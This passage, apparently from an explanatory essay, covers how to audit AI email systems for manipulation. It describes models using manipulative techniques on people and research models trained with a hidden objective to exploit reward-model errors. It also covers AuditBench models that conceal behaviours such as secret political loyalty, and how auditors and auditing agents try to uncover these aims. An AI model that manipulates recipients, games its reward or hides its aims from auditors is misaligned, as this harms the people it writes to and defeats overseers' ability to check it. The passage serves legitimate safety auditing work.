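An audit that only counts suspicious phrases therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative language, but not how much its emails change what people do. If the exercise company deleted every appeal to guilt, its count would fall, but its emails might still steer just as many people. The count is still useful because manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if she doesn't act on the email.

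Using only simulated customers could also lead an auditor to overestimate how often the model would manipulate real ones. When language models replaced human participants, the share of replies with a manipulative technique rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent for the version told to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent for the other version.

The trials are limited evidence about email because participants talked to the model for several minutes, made small decisions about imaginary products, and could not come to serious harm. An email company could still use the same design by sending volunteers emails from the trained model, the same model before training, and a careful human writer.

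### Looking for hidden aims

A model may do well in all these tests and still have learned an aim that shows only in situations nobody tried. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, built such a model to test whether auditors could discover its aim. They first trained a language model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and it also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded.

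An email-writing model trained with a reward model that predicts clicks could learn to aim for clicks. It might then use any tactic it predicts will get one, including tricks that never appeared in its training emails.

Four teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it did not find the objective. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

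The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show how much each kind of access contributed. But an outside auditor who studies an email company through seeded accounts has less access than the team that failed, because she can't choose the prompts. A company that trained its own model can give her the weights and the training emails, but a company that rents its model may not have the weights.

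Such investigations need skilled people, so Anthropic has also built auditing agents, language models that prompt another model, use investigative tools and report their findings. In 2025 the company tested one on the model with the hidden objective. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of single investigations, and a system that combined many investigations found it 42 per cent of the time.

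*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, tested agents more broadly, on 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts, rather than tools that examined the model's internal activity. Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent, apparently because it did not use that evidence.

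The agent also had more trouble auditing models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations than models that had learned it from documents. This is a problem for auditing email, because a model fine-tuned on the winners of past split tests has learned from examples. An agent's findings can save an auditor a great deal of work, but a failure to find anything is weak evidence that the model is safe. The model's written reasoning can offer clues to its aims but is not fully reliable.

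### Matching the test to the problem

The quickest way to check whether an operator is deliberately manipulating people is to read the instructions it gives the model. A benchmark that measures how often the model agrees to manipulate people then shows whether it is likely to follow such instructions. Comparing the emails it writes to pairs of recipients who differ only in whether they are in debt, or only in whether they live alone, can show whether it singles out either group.

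If the operator has a legitimate goal but the model has found manipulative ways to pursue it, the instructions will look innocent. Paired recipients are the best starting point in this case, provided their profiles contain realistic click histories. A trial with volunteers can then show whether the emails change what people do. The test in which Gemini 3 Pro was given only a goal resembles this case fairly closely, and the model still used manipulative techniques in about one in eleven replies.

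If the system is optimizing for a result nobody chose, the auditor needs the reward and the training data, and the closest test is a search for hidden aims in the model. That search may still find nothing, because the problem may not be in the model that writes the emails. Members of the exercise company can learn to cancel and wait for a discount even if every email they received was honest and the model has no hidden aim. Their behavior changes over months through the combination of what the model writes and what the rest of the software selects to send, and none of these tests of the model covers that.
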